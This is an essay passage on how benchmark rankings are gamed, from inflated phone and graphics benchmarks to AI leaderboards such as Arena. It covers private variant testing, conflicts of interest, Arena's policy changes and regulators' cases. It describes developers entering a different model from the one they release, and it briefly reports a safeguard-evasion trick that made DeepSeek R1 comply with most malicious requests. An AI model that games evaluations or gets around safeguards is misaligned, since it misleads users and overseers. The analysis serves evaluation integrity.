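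The practice continued with the Galaxy Note 3 that autumn. Ars Technica ran the Geekbench benchmark under another name, as HardOCP had done with Quake, and found that the phone's special treatment of the benchmark had inflated scores by up to 20%. AnandTech then tested phones from many companies and found that nearly every maker except Apple and Motorola had shipped at least one that did something similar. In November, Futuremark removed several Samsung and HTC devices from its phone rankings.

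Many companies did this because any company that stopped alone would have fallen in the rankings. Each gained only a few percent over rivals who did nothing, and no advantage over rivals who did the same. Developers who enter extra copies of a model on Arena are in the same position.

### What buyers got back

Two class actions in the United States ended with payments to customers, one of them over the Pentium 4, which Intel launched in November 2000. The plaintiffs in *Skold v. Intel*, in a California state court, alleged that Intel had secretly helped to write benchmarks that favoured the chip and then presented them to reviewers as independent. Intel denied this. Under a 2014 settlement, buyers of computers with an early Pentium 4 could claim $15, and Intel agreed to give $4 million to educational charities.

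The other, *Norcia v. Samsung*, began in a federal court in California in 2014 and concerned the Galaxy S4. Samsung tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, relying on a brochure in the phone's box, but an appeals court refused in 2017. In 2019 Samsung admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to a $2.8 million fund, enough to pay at most about $10 a phone. It also promised that for three years it would not ship phones in the United States that gave benchmark apps special treatment.

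Because both companies settled, no court decided whether an inflated benchmark score is a deception that entitles buyers to compensation. The settlements were too small to deter anyone, and they came late. Intel's customers waited more than twelve years for $15 on a computer that had probably cost over $1,000, and Samsung had long since stopped selling the Galaxy S4 by the time it settled.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

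The closest parallel to HardOCP's "quack" test and the disguised Geekbench is an experiment in which Chen, Yang and colleagues renamed parts of familiar software, and coding models' scores fell. A graphics driver has no good reason to perform differently when a game is renamed, but a coding model may do worse when Django is renamed simply because it had learned Django well. A drop after renaming is therefore weaker evidence against an AI developer than it was against ATI.

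Samsung's phones also resemble Llama 4, in that the version behind the score wasn't the one customers used.

The comparison with AI rankings is weaker when people judge the models' replies. Anyone who doubts a speed figure can run the same program on the same machine, check that the output is correct, and time it. If 60% of Arena's voters prefer a flattering reply to an open-ended question, no similar test can show that the other 40% were right. Critics can only argue that voters ought to want something else, or that they would choose differently if they knew more.

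Graphics cards fall in between. Frames per second is an exact measure only if every card draws the same picture. Once ATI's driver blurred the walls, someone had to decide how much the blur mattered. AI tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics or software repair, are closer to SPEC's programs. But OpenAI's engineers found that many software repair tests rejected correct answers, which rarely happens when the task is to multiply two matrices.

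Hardware engineers can also isolate the cause of a high score by switching off an optimization, running the same chip again, and attributing the difference to it. SPEC's 1.75% test works this way. Nobody can switch off preference training in a finished AI model. To measure its effect, the developer would have to train a second model without it, which outsiders seldom have the data or money to do. Outsiders also won't find a list of favoured tests in the model's files, as AnandTech did in Samsung's phone, because training spreads its effects over billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

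## Which rules keep a ranking trustworthy when the ranked companies pay for it?

Reviewers found the cause of high scores inside Samsung's phones, but outsiders can seldom do this with an AI model, so they depend more on the organisation that runs the ranking. Several of these organisations earn money from the developers they rank.

### Arena's customers

Arena began selling a service called AI Evaluations in September 2025. The company says customers get detailed analyses of how Arena's users rate their models, samples of the feedback behind the results, and a guaranteed delivery time. Sacra, an investment research firm, says developers can use the service to test unreleased models on the same platform that produces the public ranking.

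In January 2026 investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion, when its sales were running at $30 million a year (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By late June sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year. Customers pay for what they use, so this income is less predictable than subscriptions (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

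Some of Arena's investors also own parts of the companies it ranks. Lightspeed, which co-led Arena's October funding round with Khosla Ventures, has invested in Anthropic. Khosla Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, another Arena investor, have invested in OpenAI. Because these investors back competing developers, they would not all gain from the same distortion of the ranking.

Dependence on a few large customers may be the bigger worry. Felicis, which has invested in Arena, wrote that the world's leading model developers use the paid service. Arena's revenue announcement doesn't break the total down by customer. If five developers supplied half the revenue, each would pay Arena an average of $10 million a year.

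### Can the public ranking be independent?

Arena promises to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to keep the ranking free to read. It also offers flexible prices to nonprofits and makers of open-weight models. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos calls the platform "free and independent" and compares voting on it to taking part in a democracy.

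This defence has some merit. Arena computes its ranking from millions of votes with public code, so an employee couldn't simply move a customer up two places. Arena would also have a lot to lose by favouring customers. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that the business works only if people believe that nobody can buy a place, and that even the appearance of bias could drive away visitors and customers.

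A developer can benefit from paying Arena even if Arena never changes a score. The developer learns which of its variants voters like and why, and can use that to prepare a better entry. Because Arena charges by use, it also has a reason to welcome more testing. Its critics have asked for a limit on private tests, which would probably reduce its sales.

Safety evaluators face similar conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the result less. Bak-Coleman directs this criticism at groups funded by charities whose donors have also invested in AI companies, not at Arena. But Arena could help outsiders apply the same standard to it by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from each developer it ranks.

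Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines AEF-1, a 19-page standard for outside evaluators. The standard's employment question covers people who work for a developer during the evaluation, but not those who left recently or are discussing a job there. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to future models. A ranking company that needs early access to publish a score on launch day has the same reason to stay on good terms with developers.

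### How other rankings are funded

Scale AI's competing ranking, SEAL Showdown, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion in June 2025, and Scale launched the ranking that September, so Meta part-owns a company that ranks its competitors. Scale also sells training data to AI developers. Meta's stake doesn't make the votes wrong. The voters are unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries who get free access to expensive models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

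Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to companies that buy AI, and private tests to companies that make it. Its founders say that nobody pays to appear in the public rankings. They have described a "mystery shopper" policy, in which staff open accounts without revealing who they are and repeat the tests. The policy guards against a developer giving Artificial Analysis a better model than its customers get. It can't be used before a release, when the developer controls all access.

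Epoch AI is a nonprofit that gets much of its money from charitable grants, especially from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Grants make it less dependent on sales to developers, but not fully independent, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Dustin Moskovitz, a main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic.

The TPC and SPEC, two older benchmark organisations, are also funded by the companies they rank. Database and hardware makers pay them membership fees and help write their rules. Arena deals with each customer separately, whereas members of the TPC and SPEC are rivals who can inspect one another's results, and each has a reason to object if another gets special treatment.

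### The rules compared

The table also includes MLPerf, a family of speed tests that the industry group MLCommons runs for AI hardware and software. The entries describe the rules as of 2025.

| Rule | TPC | SPEC | MLPerf | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested product is on sale | Yes, or within months | Yes, or within months | Yes, in its "available" category | Open to the public, or within two weeks | No |
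| Full configuration disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Results audited | By a certified auditor | By other members | By other entrants, with some spot audits | No outside audit | No outside audit known |
| Every submission published | No | No | No | Public models only | No |
| Questions hidden or renewed | No | No | No | Visitors bring new ones | Hidden for 60% of the index |
| Private tests capped | No | No | No | No | No cap known |
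| Formal way to dispute a result | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in its policy | None known |

The hardware organisations don't cap private tests either, but they have less need to. A computer that runs a program in 100 seconds will take about 100 seconds next time, so a company gains little by repeating the test and keeping the fastest result. SPEC also reduces the effect of luck by requiring two or three runs of its processor tests and using the slower of two or the middle of three as the official figure, whereas a developer that publishes the best of 27 variants keeps only the highest score.

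AI rankings are better than the TPC's database benchmarks at keeping questions hidden or renewing them. Database makers know the TPC's queries in advance, but nobody knows exactly what Arena's visitors will ask.

Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon while only selected users had access to it, but the model first appeared on Arena six days after its general release.

### What Arena changed

After the trouble over Llama 4, Willison records, Arena said it would update its policies to prevent similar confusion. Under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may have a model ranked shortly before general release only if it announces publicly that the model will be available within two weeks and confirms in writing that the ranked and released versions will be identical. Visitors must also be able to chat with the model on Arena. If the released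 version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

This rule should stop a repeat of Llama 4, because a difference that large is easy to detect. Meta's experimental Maverick should have won about 70% of its contests against the downloadable version. Arena would need fewer than 50 direct contests, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of noticing that gap. It would need about 2,400 if the two versions were only 20 points apart, so a developer that made small adjustments after the test would be hard to catch.

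Other changes affected how Arena counts votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists them by date:

- In July 2025 Arena tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and began giving less weight to pairs of models that met often.
- On 17 September 2025 it began filtering out users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.
- A day later it introduced a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested privately before release.
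- In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests inserted into ordinary chats, and corrected for a bias towards the model on the left.

The new weights help with uneven sampling but make the estimates less precise. Suppose model A meets B 900 times and C 100 times. A simple average of A's results would mostly measure how it does against B. Weighting each vote by the inverse of how often that pairing occurs makes the two opponents count equally, but half of the result then depends on 100 votes. The standard error of A's win rate rises from 1.6 percentage points to 2.6. Arena correctly reported wider confidence intervals and more ties after the change.

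LMArena first proposed the "preliminary" label only for developers that had tested more than ten models at once, and would have removed it after 2,000 new votes. The label now applies to any model tested privately and comes off after "enough fresh votes", but the policy sets no number.

That number matters because votes from before the release still count toward the score. Arena estimates that the best of 50 equally good variants gains 11 points from luck after 3,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes would reduce this gain to 6.6 points (11 × 3,000/5,000). The label could therefore disappear while more than half of the gain from luck remains. The policy also lets a private test end after as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 variants would gain nearly 20 points from luck.

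Arena could remove this advantage by discarding the earlier votes. It has done something similar at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings from votes cast on or after 1 July. It gave no reason in the changelog.

### The critics' five recommendations

The researchers who criticised Arena in April 2025, most of them from the developer Cohere, made five recommendations. The next table compares these recommendations with Arena's current policy.

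| Recommendation | Current policy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Only the developer sees them | No |
| Cap the number of private variants | As many as the system can handle | No |
| Set clear rules for retiring models | A public list, but only examples of reasons | Partly |
| Sample models more fairly | Usually equal chances, with exceptions | Partly |
| Publish all tests, retirements and sampling rates | A list of retired models | Partly |

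The policy also requires at least 20% of contests to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may adjust these to protect the ranking or improve the experience for users. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave the example of sampling new and leading models more often, which the newer version omits. The April version also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The newer version doesn't mention this, so readers can't tell from it whether developers still can.

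Outsiders seem to have less access to votes than before. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in mid-2025, promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from 1 July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. The policies from 2026 promise only "a fraction of the data". Arena released the full history of its rankings in April 2026, which is useful for studying trends, but old scores can't show whether Arena counted the votes correctly.

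Arena has therefore changed how it counts votes and labels scores, while still letting developers test in private. Revenue may be one reason, since private tests are part of what Arena sells. But Arena was already defending private testing in April 2025, five months before it launched the paid service, on the grounds that it helps developers find the models people like. So revenue from the service didn't create that view, though Arena would now lose money by giving it up.

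### What stricter rules would cost

If Arena published every private score, developers could no longer choose which scores to disclose, but they might also stop much of their testing there. They would have to show rivals their failed experiments and hint at what they planned to release. They could avoid this by testing variants on their own users, as xAI and OpenAI have done, and the public would then learn even less. A milder rule would be to publish only the number of variants tested. Readers could then estimate how much luck might have raised a score without seeing what the developer had tried.

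A cap on private tests has to be very low to make much difference. If variants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, limiting a developer to ten private tests instead of 27 cuts its average gain only from 41 points to 32. A cap of two would cut the gain to 12, but would also stop developers from making useful comparisons, such as between short and long answers in several languages. Developers could get around the cap by running their own contests first and entering only the winner.

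Requiring the ranked model to be on sale is less burdensome. The main drawback is that it delays scores, which sometimes matters because outside test results are especially useful when a company is releasing a powerful model gradually. A ranking could still publish such a model's score but keep it in a separate list until customers can use the model, much as MLPerf puts products that are not yet available in a separate category.

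Disclosing the full configuration takes little computing. For a closed AI model, the disclosure would cover the exact version, the reasoning effort, the system prompt and any tools, without revealing how the developer trained the model. Some developers would object to publishing a system prompt they had spent months refining, but without it a customer may not be able to reproduce the behaviour that won the votes.

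Keeping the questions secret also hides the tester's mistakes. A ranking organisation could let an outside auditor check the questions, or publish them once it has replaced them. The secrecy is also incomplete, because to test a closed model, the tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's own computers and rely on a promise that the developer won't keep them.

Audits take time, which is a serious problem when models change every few weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 led the Intelligence Index for three weeks, so a month-long audit would have confirmed its lead only after the lead had ended. Spot checks are faster and cheaper, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If an auditor checks one entry in ten and always catches cheating in the entries it checks, a developer that cheats has a 90% chance of keeping the benefit, so the penalty must be more than nine times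 that benefit. Removing a model until its developer submits an honest version may not be enough. Excluding the developer's next model from the ranking would be a much larger penalty, but would also leave the ranking incomplete.

Someone other than the ranking company would need to decide formal disputes over results. Rivals are well placed to notice problems, and the TPC and SPEC make use of this. But rivals can also waste one another's time with weak complaints, and a committee of competitors may be slow to punish something that several of its members do. A small panel without financial ties to developers could avoid some of this, if qualified people without such ties can be found.

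### Testing by governments

Public bodies don't need to sell anything to the developers they test. The two best-known public bodies that test advanced AI are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both bodies mainly examine security and dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, so their work complements a ranking for everyday chat but doesn't replace it.

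CAISI sometimes compares companies' models directly. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%. Arena's voters would hardly notice such a difference, and might even prefer the model that refuses less.

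Governments have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but a Chinese developer has as much reason to want an independent check of them as Cohere had to want one of Arena's rankings. The institutes' early tests of unreleased models also depended on voluntary agreements, which gave developers some influence over what the institutes could examine.

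The United States government already runs and pays for a public ranking in another part of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has long tested face recognition software. Developers send in their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers with photographs the developers don't have. Each developer may submit new software only about once every four months, and NIST publishes the error rates.

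The method would be difficult to copy for leading language models. They need far more computing power than a face recognition program, and few developers would hand over the files of a closed model. Four months is also longer than many models stay current. Some of the method's rules would still work in a smaller test, run perhaps twice a year on the models that developers are selling.

### False claims about test results

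Consumer regulators have acted against AI companies over accuracy claims. In the United States, a company needs evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule in December 2024 to IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as among the most accurate on the market. According to the FTC's complaint, the software was not among the top hundred in NIST's public ranking, which gave the regulator a specific result to compare with the advertisement. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable testing.

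The FTC brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent tests found it was 53% accurate on ordinary text. The company had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support.

Pieces Technologies sold AI for summarising hospital patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that whenever it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

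These cases are easier than most disputes about AI rankings, because the regulators could argue that the advertised figures were wrong or unsupported. A company that claims first place on Arena can usually point to a page that lists it first, and "Smartest AI in the world" may be too vague for a regulator to test. A regulator would have a stronger case when a true score misleads people about what they are getting, as when Meta advertised Maverick with the score of a version customers couldn't download.

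A disclosure rule like the one in Texas would suit such claims better than a ban. Meta would have had to state clearly that the score belonged to another version, and xAI would have had to say that Grok 3's highest mathematics scores came from 64 answers to each question. Neither company would have needed to change its model or withdraw its score.
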